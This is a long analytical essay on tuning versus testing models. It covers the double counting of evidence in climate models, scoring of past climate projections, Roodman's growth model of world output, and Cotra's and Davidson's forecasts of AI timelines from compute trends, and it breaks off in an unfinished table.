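Suppose model A has only one setting, which gives the data a probability of 0.6. Model B has ten equally weighted settings. One gives the data a probability of 0.9, and the other nine give 0.02 each. B's best setting fits better than A does, but B's average is

0.1 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.108

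The data favour A over B by 0.6 / 0.108, or about 5.6 to 1, because most of B's settings made the data very unlikely.

The same data also tune B. If B is correct, they raise the probability of its best setting from 10% to 83%. Using one set of data for both purposes causes no error here, but the example also shows two ways in which it could.

| How the modeller calculates B's score | A | B | Apparent result |
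|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the original weights (correct) | 0.6 | 0.108 | Favours A by 5.6 to 1 |
| Best setting only | 0.6 | 0.9 | Favours B by 1.5 to 1 |
| Average over weights already updated on these data | 0.6 | 0.753 | Favours B by 1.3 to 1 |

Scoring B only at its best setting ignores the nine settings that failed. A modeller makes this mistake by tuning a model, presenting the final version and citing its fit. Updating the weights and then scoring B on the same data counts the same evidence twice. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who suspects someone because of an earring found at the crime scene, then becomes more confident on remembering the earring.

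The last calculation would be correct for new data. If an independent set of observations gave every setting the same probabilities as before, it would favour B by about 1.3 to 1 and cut A's overall lead from 5.6 to 4.4. This would be valid evidence for B, because B was tuned before the new data were used and they could have counted against it.

B could also do better if there were good independent reasons, such as a laboratory measurement, to expect its best setting. It would overtake A if those reasons justified giving that setting a weight above about 66% before the data came in. The modeller's knowledge that the setting fits the data could not justify such a weight.

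Climate scientists already use the same data both to tune models and to test them. Steele and Werndl discuss a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who compared simulations driven only by human influences with others that also included natural ones, such as changes in the sun. Harvey and Kaufmann varied climate sensitivity and aerosol cooling, found the version closest to the temperature record, and discarded those that fitted significantly worse. Every surviving version included natural influences, and none had aerosol cooling above 1.5 watts per square metre, half the largest value tried. So they used the temperature record both to tune the aerosol parameter and to support models with natural influences over those without.

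### The statistical price of reusing data

Many scientists don't use Bayesian methods, so Steele and Werndl also examined other ways of comparing models. One is cross-validation, in which the modeller leaves out one data point, tunes the model to the others, measures how well it predicts the missing point, and repeats this for every point. Each test uses data withheld from that round of tuning, although the whole procedure uses every point for both tuning and testing.

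The Akaike information criterion, in the version for small samples, tunes each model to all the data and then adds a penalty:

score = −ln(L)/n + p/n + p(p + 1) / (n(n − p − 1))

Here L is the probability of the data under the best setting, n is the number of data points and p is the number of free parameters. A lower score is better. The first term alone would make the model look better than it is, because the modeller chose the setting to fit those points. The other two terms correct for that.

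The correction is large when data are scarce. With 20 data points, a model with six free parameters has to make the data nearly 1,000 times as probable as a model with two does to get an equal score. With 200 points, it has to make them only about 66 times as probable. The formula assumes the data points are independent, which is doubtful for successive years of a temperature record. It also counts only the parameters the modeller reports, so it can't correct for designs someone tried and abandoned.

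### Why a successful prediction may still be special

Steele and Werndl acknowledge that the Bayesian argument leaves some serious problems unsolved. One is that the data may have influenced which models exist. Modellers have presumably dismissed many designs that could never have matched the past, so the remaining models are not a fair sample of what seemed plausible beforehand. A Bayesian can try to reconstruct the weights that someone who hadn't seen the data would have given these models, but this is difficult.

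Another problem is that past data may be irrelevant to the future, for example if the relationship between carbon dioxide and clouds changes in a much warmer world. Climate scientists disagree about how serious this is.

Every available model may also be wrong. The ratio of 5.6 to 1 compares A only with B. Judging whether the data support A overall would require knowing how probable the data were under all the models nobody has thought of, which no one can calculate. Splitting the historical data into one part for tuning and another for testing would not solve any of these problems.

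In his talk *Model Tuning and Predictivism* (2014), the philosopher Mathias Frisch rejects both the ban on using tuning data as evidence and the claim that tuning is simply hypothesis testing. He defends "weak predictivism", the view that in some cases, including climate modelling, a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a match achieved by tuning. His reason, given in *A Philosopher’s Look at Model-Tuning* (2014), is that a model can have good features that are hard to detect directly, and successful predictions are evidence that it has them.

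If two models match past warming equally well, but one does so only because its errors cancel out, even the people who built them may be unable to tell which is which. A successful prediction under new conditions makes it more likely that a model is the sound one.

This is compatible with the arithmetic for models A and B, where the modeller knew every setting and its weight. Nobody knows all the settings and weights for a climate model with dozens of parameters and a long history of discarded designs. Steele and Werndl are right that reusing data is not a logical error, but in practice it is hard to calculate how strongly a tuned match supports a model. A prediction recorded before the outcome is easier to evaluate, because an outsider doesn't need to know how many settings the modeller tried.

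### Scoring the old projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested 17 past projections in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They searched for papers published before the early 1990s that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, but left the fourth report, from 2007, out of the main count because ten years was too short for a useful test.

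The researchers compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication date to 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% uncertainty range for the difference between the projected and observed warming rates included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

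The projections from the 1970s are especially good tests. At the time, people thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so modellers could hardly have tuned their models to a recent warming trend.

But a wrong temperature does not necessarily mean a wrong model. Each projection combined a calculation of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases and other influences with an assumption about how those influences would change. The second depends on population, technology and politics, which climate models do not try to predict. Hausfather and colleagues therefore scored the projections again, using the warming per unit of forcing:

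implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the result is roughly the warming that would accompany that increase. The researchers calculated it for each projection and for the real world, using independent estimates of the actual forcing. This time 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

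They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The scores for six of the projections show how the correction could help or hurt.

| Projection | Skill on temperature alone | Consistent? | Skill after correcting for forcing | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | Yes | 0.41 | No |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | No | 0.42 | No |
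| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | No | 0.81 | Yes |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | No | 0.79 | Yes |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | No | 0.28 | No |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | Yes | 0.86 | Yes |

The average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections overstates how much the correction improved the results. The correction also made some of the uncertainty ranges much wider, because estimates of past forcing are uncertain, and a wider range makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. The 17 projections are not fully independent, since three came from a single model run under different scenarios. Even so, an average score of 0.69 means the projections did far better than a forecast of no change.

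### Separating input error from model error

The NASA scientist James Hansen made the three 1988 projections, and his testimony to the US Congress that year made them famous. Critics often cite them as a failure. The middle scenario, which Hansen considered the most plausible, projected about 54% more warming than occurred. But its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model's response per unit of forcing was perhaps 20% too strong. On this rough calculation, the wrong inputs account for about half the error, and the rest is within the uncertainty.

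The two kinds of error call for different remedies. A modeller who attributed all of the 54% to the climate physics might weaken the model's response too much, making the next projection too cool. A government deciding whether to cut emissions mainly needs the response to be right, because emissions are what it is trying to change. Someone who must finish a sea wall by a certain year needs both the response and the emissions to be right.

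The correction also showed that J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which had one of the best scores on temperature alone, was accurate because two errors roughly cancelled. Like several others of its time, the projection assumed that the atmosphere adjusts immediately to extra carbon dioxide, ignoring the heat that the ocean absorbs, which made its response too strong. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too weak.

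A forecaster could abuse this method by blaming every failure on the inputs. Hausfather and colleagues were partly protected against this because the old papers had published their assumptions, independent researchers had estimated the real forcing, and the same formula applied to every projection, including those it made look worse. The method is limited by its assumption that temperature follows forcing closely. In Hansen's low-emissions scenario, forcing stops growing after 2000 while the simulated ocean is still adjusting to earlier changes, so the formula gives a misleadingly strong response.

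RealClimate (2019) concluded from the study that current models are probably getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". The results support the basic physics that old and new models share. They are weaker evidence for the details of current models, which represent clouds, ice and oceans in ways the early models did not. Some of those current models soon turned out to be too sensitive.

### History matching

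Modellers can't wait thirty years to test each new model, so they need ways to use existing observations without fitting them too closely. History matching does this by ruling out settings instead of searching for a single best one. Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning*, applied it to the atmospheric model of a French climate centre.

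The modeller chooses measurements that the model should reproduce and decides how large an error to tolerate in each. They then run the model a limited number of times with widely varying settings. To these runs they fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, which estimates the results at all the other settings and the uncertainty of those estimates. The modeller discards every setting whose estimated result falls outside the tolerance, then repeats the process within the remaining settings, using new runs and sometimes new measurements.

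The French group first tested settings in a single column of atmosphere, which takes little computing power to simulate. It compared the results with very detailed simulations that calculate the air movements in clouds explicitly. Only settings that produced reasonable clouds went on to the global model, where the group checked the global energy balance. This made it harder for a setting to succeed through cancelling errors, as Mitchell's projection had.

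Tuning the previous version by hand had taken more than two years and involved 15 successive versions of the full climate model. For each, the group had changed between three and ten parameters, one at a time, which can hide how they compensate for one another. After changing the model's vertical resolution, the group used history matching to automatically find a tuning as good as the manual one.

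Rejecting the settings that fit the data poorly does not avoid double counting. If a modeller rejected every setting of model B that gave the data a probability below 0.05, one of the ten settings would remain. Its good fit would not be new evidence for B, and A would still be ahead by 5.6 to 1. But when several settings remain, the modeller can run them all and report how far their projections differ, which a single tuned version would not show. The modeller still has to judge how poor a fit to tolerate, and a stricter tolerance will make the remaining projections look more certain.

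### Models that ran too hot

The IPCC faced a similar problem with whole models when it prepared its sixth assessment report, published from 2021. Its earlier reports had mostly averaged the climate models, treating each as an equally good estimate, but this no longer looked reasonable with the CMIP6 models. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 27% of them had a higher climate sensitivity than any model in the previous round, and 18% exceeded 5 °C. Evidence from past climates, modern observations and studies of individual processes pointed to a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

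Many of the most sensitive models also simulated past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating that period too. The IPCC therefore replaced the simple average of the models with what it called assessed warming. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming, and combined that average with a simpler climate model set to the best estimate of sensitivity. This lowered the projected temperature in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7 °C compared with the simple average, depending on the emissions scenario.

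The IPCC published these results only for a few global quantities, so researchers studying local heatwaves or crops had no equivalent results to use. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, warned that many would go on averaging all the models and overstate the effects. As a shortcut, they proposed selecting models by their transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, has doubled after about 70 years. Keeping only the models with a response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C closely reproduced the IPCC's global projections but discarded about 40% of the models.

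If models are weighted by how well they match past warming, it again matters which ones were tuned to it. A test based on the twentieth-century record would favour the Hamburg group's model, which was tuned to that record, over an untuned model that missed. The IPCC's use of evidence from the distant past reduces this problem, because few groups are likely to have tuned their models to the ice age.

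Planners who need to consider the worst cases have reason to keep the rejected hot models, because Carbon Brief puts the chance that the real climate sensitivity exceeds 5 °C at more than 5%. Researchers can also use every model if they study the world at 2 °C of warming instead of in a particular year, since a model that warms too fast can still give useful information about rainfall or heatwaves at 2 °C. Policymakers then need a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2 °C.

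## Roodman's growth model, fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE

David Roodman's model of economic growth is much less constrained than climate models, which modellers tune within a framework of established physics. Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, estimated all four of his model's parameters from a single series of historical figures for gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Gross world product is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) reported that if the historical pattern continues, world output will most likely become infinite around 2047.

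Roodman did not expect that to happen. He took the result as a sign that growth could speed up enormously, most plausibly through AI, or that the world economy is unstable and could collapse. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that growth depletes, output shot up and then crashed.

### The growth equation

The mathematics is in a technical paper, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Without its random element, the model is

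growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ

Y is world output, in billions of 1990 dollars. The parameter s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is. δ is a constant gain or loss that doesn't depend on the size of the economy, such as the gradual loss of knowledge and equipment. A fourth parameter, σ, sets the size of random shocks such as plagues and wars. Shocks occur at every moment and affect all later growth, so growth in a simulated history can take off thousands of years earlier or later than it did in reality.

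The exponent B matters most, because it determines how the growth rate changes as the economy gets larger. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, while if B is 1, the growth rate doubles every time output doubles. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.47.

The economic reason to expect a positive B is that any number of people can use the same idea. Doubling the world's workers, skills and machines should double output, and doubling its technology as well should quadruple it. The larger economy can then invest more in all of these inputs. In Roodman's simplest example, each input grows from 1 unit to 2 and then to 6, while output grows from 1 to 4 and then to 36.

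Any positive B eventually produces infinite output, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. With B at 0.55, each takes about 68% as long. Starting from output in 2019 and ignoring shocks, the fitted equation gives doublings of 8.1 years, 5.5 years, 3.8 years, 2.6 years and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but their lengths add up to a finite total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. When δ is negligible, as it is today, the total is

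years until infinite output = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

At 2019's level of output, the fitted equation gives a growth rate of 7.1%, which implies that output would become infinite in about 25 years. Roodman's full calculation, which includes shocks, gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. It gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite.

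In Roodman's data, the world economy grew by 2.9% in 2019, not 7.1%. Putting 2.9% into the formula gives a wait of just over 60 years, until the early 2080s. The model doesn't allow for this correction because it calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, without using recent growth rates.

### Choices that move the date

Roodman estimated the parameter values statistically, but he still had to choose the data. He fitted the model to four versions of the series.

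| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly preferred the last version. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when innovations probably spread differently, and using every tenth year reduces the influence of short-term fluctuations. Both reasons are sensible, but the four medians span 32 years, as wide as the 95% range around 2047, which covers only the uncertainty within the preferred version. Fitting the same equation to population instead of output moves the median to 2175.

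The estimated exponent also depends on the statistical method. Kremer (1993), an earlier study of population over the very long run, used a simpler method that gave an exponent of about 1.03. Roodman's method gives 0.56 for population. He tested it on artificial histories generated by his own model, and it recovered the true exponent with almost no bias. This shows that the method works if the model's equation is right, but the test can't show whether the equation is right.

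### From economic history to AI timelines

Open Philanthropy was interested in explosive growth because it wanted to know how soon transformative AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. A forecast of when growth would reach that level therefore looked like evidence about when such AI might arrive. Roodman's colleague Holden Karnofsky used the projection in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He wrote that the economy was "on track" to reach infinite size before 2100 if the past pattern continued.

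Roodman's equation, however, has no variable that measures AI. The link is an inference that growth can't accelerate this much without a cause, and that AI is the most likely one. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains past growth in a way that weakens this inference. Growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years, but output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Davidson attributes the change partly to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as countries grow richer. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Once richer families began having fewer children, more output no longer led to more people. AI systems that can do research might restore the feedback loop, since a richer economy could build more of them, but a model fitted to the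 old loop can't be used to predict when that will happen.

### Predicting each period from the ones before

When Roodman started simulations in 10,000 BCE, actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated values. He had tuned the parameters to the same output figures, so counting the match as confirmation would use the same data twice.

Roodman therefore ran a stricter test. He fitted the model only to the data before a given year, ran thousands of simulations forward to that year, and recorded the percentile of the simulations at which real output fell. He did this for 14 observations between 1600 and 2019. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern over time.

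Actual output deviated from the model's simulations in runs of highs and lows. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, even though the later fits included the earlier surge. The four most recent results, from 1990 to 2019, were all low relative to the simulations. The industrial take-off was faster than earlier history implied, and recent growth has been slower than the model implied.

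The final version of the equation also overestimates some growth rates and underestimates others. The table compares its rates, without shocks, with the averages in Roodman's data.

| Starting year | Growth rate from the equation | Recorded average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 0.16% | 0.08% (to 1500) |
| 1500 | 0.32% | 0.31% (to 1820) |
| 1820 | 0.56% | 0.84% (to 1870) |
| 1870 | 0.71% | 2.1% (to 1913) |
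| 1960 | 2.2% | 4.9% (to 1970) |
| 1990 | 4.1% | 3.1% (to 2000) |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 3.5% (to 2019) |

World growth was faster in the 1960s than in either of the later periods, even though the economy kept getting bigger. This is a serious problem for a forecast that depends on growth rising with output, especially because the recent figures are the most reliable in the series.

The predicted date has also moved later. With data only up to 2000, the median was 2031, which was 31 years away. Adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047, which was still 28 years away.

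Roodman's test is not fully out-of-sample, because he knew all of this history when he chose the equation. A prediction from 1960 is a cleaner case. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke, but the equation did point to that year. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 instead of continuing to accelerate, and had halved by 2020.

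### How the ancient figures were made

Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE. Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person, and both contain assumptions.

For 10,000 BCE he took a population of 4 million and an income of $400 a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison considered the minimum for subsistence. That gives output of $1.6 billion. Maddison also provided incomes for 1 CE, 1000 CE and various years from 1500 onwards. For the dates in between, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population grew from 4 million to 168 million and income from $400 to $467, which implies

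income = 400 × (population in millions / 4)^0.041

In 1000 BCE the population was 50 million, so the formula gives $444, the figure in Roodman's table. Of the 36 observations in his preferred series, 18 have incomes interpolated this way, and a nineteenth is the $400 starting point. The assumption produces at least one error, which Roodman points out himself. In his series, world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 because population fell, but historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land.

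The income assumptions have little effect on the ancient growth rates, though. Income rose by 17% over those first 10,000 years while population rose 42-fold, so almost all the growth in output comes from the population estimates, which are weak. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, calls the usual method educated guesswork and finds that few of the published series are independent, because their compilers copied and adjusted earlier ones. Roodman's ancient figures come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of gorillas.

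Ben Garfinkel criticized the data more broadly in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020). He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Kremer had taken the figures from McEvedy and Jones, as Roodman later did. If the people making such estimates filled gaps with their own assumptions about population growth, a model fitted to the estimates may partly recover those assumptions. Garfinkel concluded that there was very little evidence of steadily accelerating growth before the Industrial Revolution, and that a single transition around that time explained the record at least as well as steady acceleration did.

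Whether growth speeds up or slows down between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE in Roodman's series depends on the uncertain figure for output in 1 CE. With the figure Roodman used, output grows by an average of 0.073% a year from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.083% a year from then until 1500, a slight acceleration. If output in 1 CE was 50% higher, the rates become 0.081% and 0.056%, and growth slows down. An error of that size is quite possible, since the source Roodman used for uncertainty ranges gives a margin of 75% either way for the population in 1 CE.

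Roodman had allowed for bad data in several ways. He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also lowered and then raised the whole series in proportion to its uncertainty, which moved the median date only to 2050 and 2043 respectively. The date therefore depends little on the overall level of the ancient figures, but shifting them all in the same direction doesn't test whether growth sped up or slowed down between them. He also tried a different output series, by the economist Brad De Long, which moved the date nine years earlier. This check is not fully independent, because De Long estimated ancient incomes from population growth, using Kremer's population figures, which again came largely from McEvedy and Jones.

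### The defenders' reply

Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel had asked whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which requires B to be 1, but any B above 0 leads to infinite output. Roodman is right, but when Garfinkel fitted an exponent to population data up to 1700, the plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both ordinary exponential growth and considerable acceleration, so the data don't rule out either.

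Roodman also argued that without an explicit model of the random errors, nobody can say how well a curve fits, because any mismatch could be dismissed as noise. His own model includes one, so its mismatches with the data can be measured. He accepted that these mismatches might mean that growth speeds up in episodes, and that all the episodes might be in the past.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too noisy to use, but noted that discarding them also removes some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth in that period was slower than continuous acceleration predicts. That leaves the period since 1500, when the data are better and growth clearly accelerated. He also thought a theory with separate growth rates for foraging, farming and industry needed stronger evidence, because it has more parameters to adjust. Garfinkel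 replied that a single transition from farming to industry, spread over a few centuries, would produce the same acceleration after 1500. He seems right about this, and the slowdown since the 1960s is easier to explain if the transition is over.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that his conclusions would largely hold even if Garfinkel was right. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had modelled history as a series of separate growth modes, each much faster than the last. Hanson calculated that if the next transition resembled the earlier ones, then within a century the world economy could begin doubling every two weeks or less. Karnofsky admitted there was no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. Hanson's model draws on only two transitions, the rise of farming and the rise of industry, so it gives some reason to take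 a third seriously but very little basis for dating it.

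## The biological anchors report and the takeoff model built on it

Roodman's growth model has no variable for AI. Open Philanthropy's other main forecast, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone could afford it. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra estimated the requirement by comparison with brains, genomes and evolution. The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander.

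Tom Davidson built a more elaborate model on the biological anchors report in 2023. Both give later dates than most forecasters now expect. Most of the difference comes from one number, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, which Cotra had spent little time on.

### From brains to training compute

Cotra considered six hypotheses about the compute required, each tied to a biological quantity that she called an anchor. Three of them assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than the human brain, and share a formula:

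training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the network performs for each second of its own experience. Cotra centred it on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of adjustable weights, which she put at about 3 × 10^14 by assuming about the same ratio of operations to weights as existing networks have. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the network's size. With α at about 0.8, a network ten times larger needs about six times as many examples.

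H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the network must work on an example before it becomes clear how well it did. It differs from METR's time horizon, which describes finished systems. A customer service call gives feedback within minutes, whereas learning a new skill may take months. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Training compute is proportional to H, so raising H from one second to one year increases compute about 30-million-fold. She therefore treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses.

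| Anchor | Starting point | Weight | Median operations needed in 2020 | Years for algorithms to halve the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation as a person grows up | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in seconds or minutes | 20% | 10^31 | 3 |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 |
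| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in months or years | 15% | 10^38 | 2 |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' brains throughout evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 |

The remaining 10% is the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She thought the compute in the evolution anchor would very probably be enough, because AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less compute than evolution used. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or less would be enough, but could see how someone might say one in three. She gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of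 the compute needed for training.

She also cut off the low end of each distribution. AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 operations in training. If that were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would probably have built it already. She ruled out anything below that figure and discounted values up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. This is a reasonable way to tune the forecast to the observation that transformative AI did not yet exist.

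Cotra's treatment of the evolution anchor is harder to defend. She believed that engineers could improve on evolution in fairly straightforward ways, which would have justified a lower estimate. She left the estimate unchanged, partly to make up for computation she might have missed, which she called "an easy fudge". She also thought it would be strange for the evolution anchor to fall below the long-horizon one, so she was choosing the value partly by looking at the result.

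Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Combining six anchors made the estimate very wide. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Alexander was unsure whether this showed good design or luck. It is weak support for the anchors, since inaccurate anchors can cancel out as easily as accurate ones.

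### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Cotra projected three trends to turn a compute requirement into a date. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's output. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years.

Cotra's spending forecast was bold for 2020. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, as a commenter pointed out in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. By that estimate, Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5, and the superforecasters' forecast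 for 2024 was too low by a factor of 11. The same model also gave very different dates with the two sets of forecasts. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* attributes most of that gap to the long-run trends in spending and hardware prices.

Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and had done "very little research" into it. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. They also showed that the running time of software for a family of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over two decades. One of Cotra's colleagues read an older survey of six fields as giving halving times of 13 to 36 months.

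She then slowed the rate to one halving every two to three and a half years. She argued that researchers had been competing directly on these narrow benchmarks, which nobody could do for a transformative system that did not exist. Such a system might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

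### What Davidson's model added

In Cotra's model, AI does not affect its own development before it becomes transformative. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) reports results from a model in which AI takes over work gradually and speeds up the research that improves it. As training runs grow, AI can do a larger share of the tasks people are paid for, including research on chips and algorithms. Once it can do 6% of all economic tasks, investors "wake up" and spending rises faster. The extra research and money lead to larger and more efficient training runs, which produce AI that can do more tasks.

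In Davidson's model, with his best-guess settings, AI can do 20% of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by about 2040. Alexander gives the median as 2043, which by his figures is ten years earlier than Cotra's. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can change the model's parameters. The group that programmed the model also built the website.

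Several important parameters had no direct data behind them. One was the training compute needed to automate every task, which Davidson put at 10^36 operations using 2022 algorithms. Another was the effective compute gap, the ratio between that requirement and the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks. Nobody had observed AI at either level of automation. Davidson chose a gap of 10,000 after weighing seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. The 6% threshold at which investors wake up was also an assumption.

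A critic who read the code found a further assumption, which the list of parameters did not show. The program calculates the requirement for every level of automation from just two numbers, the requirement for 100% (R) and the gap (G):

| Share of tasks automated | Compute required |
|---|---|
| 100% | R |
| 50% | R / G^(4/7) |
| 20% | R / G |
| 5% | R / G^(9.5/7) |

Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32. R rises from 10^36 to 10^39 and G from 10^4 to 10^7, while the requirement for 5% falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks has therefore cut the requirement for the easiest ones by a factor of about twelve, and investors in the model wake up about two and a half years sooner.

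There is no obvious economic reason for this. When the critic rewrote the code so that the early levels did not depend on the gap, changing the gap no longer affected the wake-up date, and going from 20% to 100% took 11 years instead of 8.6. The formula also conflicted with Davidson's own view. He thought that going from 1% to 20% would take at least roughly as large an increase in compute as going from 20% to 100%, but in the code the whole range below 20% covers only half as many orders of magnitude as the range above it. Adjusting the rewritten code to match his view made the forecast a little over two years earlier.

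In 2025 Epoch AI released a related model, GATE, which combines compute, automation and economic growth. In GATE, investment depends on the returns investors expect, so the model needs no separate threshold at which they recognize AI's potential. It still needs an assumption about how much compute full automation requires.

### What happened to effective compute

By 2025 Epoch AI had estimated how fast training compute was growing and algorithms were improving, and John Crox used its figures to update Davidson's model. Alexander drew on Crox's work for his retrospective, but he and Crox give different growth rates for effective compute.

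| | Forecasters' assumption | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Crox | 2.5-fold a year | about 12-fold a year |
| Alexander | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |

The right-hand figures differ because the two writers use different growth rates for physical compute. Both assume algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Crox's 12 therefore implies that physical compute grows about 4-fold a year, while Alexander uses 3.6-fold. Crox pointed out that Epoch AI's own figures were slightly inconsistent. Epoch's headline estimate for physical compute was 4.6-fold growth a year, but spending growth of 2.6-fold and a 35% improvement in hardware give only 3.5-fold.

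The assumptions probably differ because of hardware prices. Crox's 2.5 comes from Davidson's settings for spending, world output and software, which multiply to about 2.4, so cheaper chips can account for little of it. If a dollar bought 50% more compute each year, 2.4 would become 3.6. Alexander's figure covers Cotra as well as Davidson, and his list of components includes the price of compute.

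Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI at about 12 orders of magnitude. The table gives the time needed to cover that distance at each growth rate, calculated with the waiting-time formula.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years | Date |
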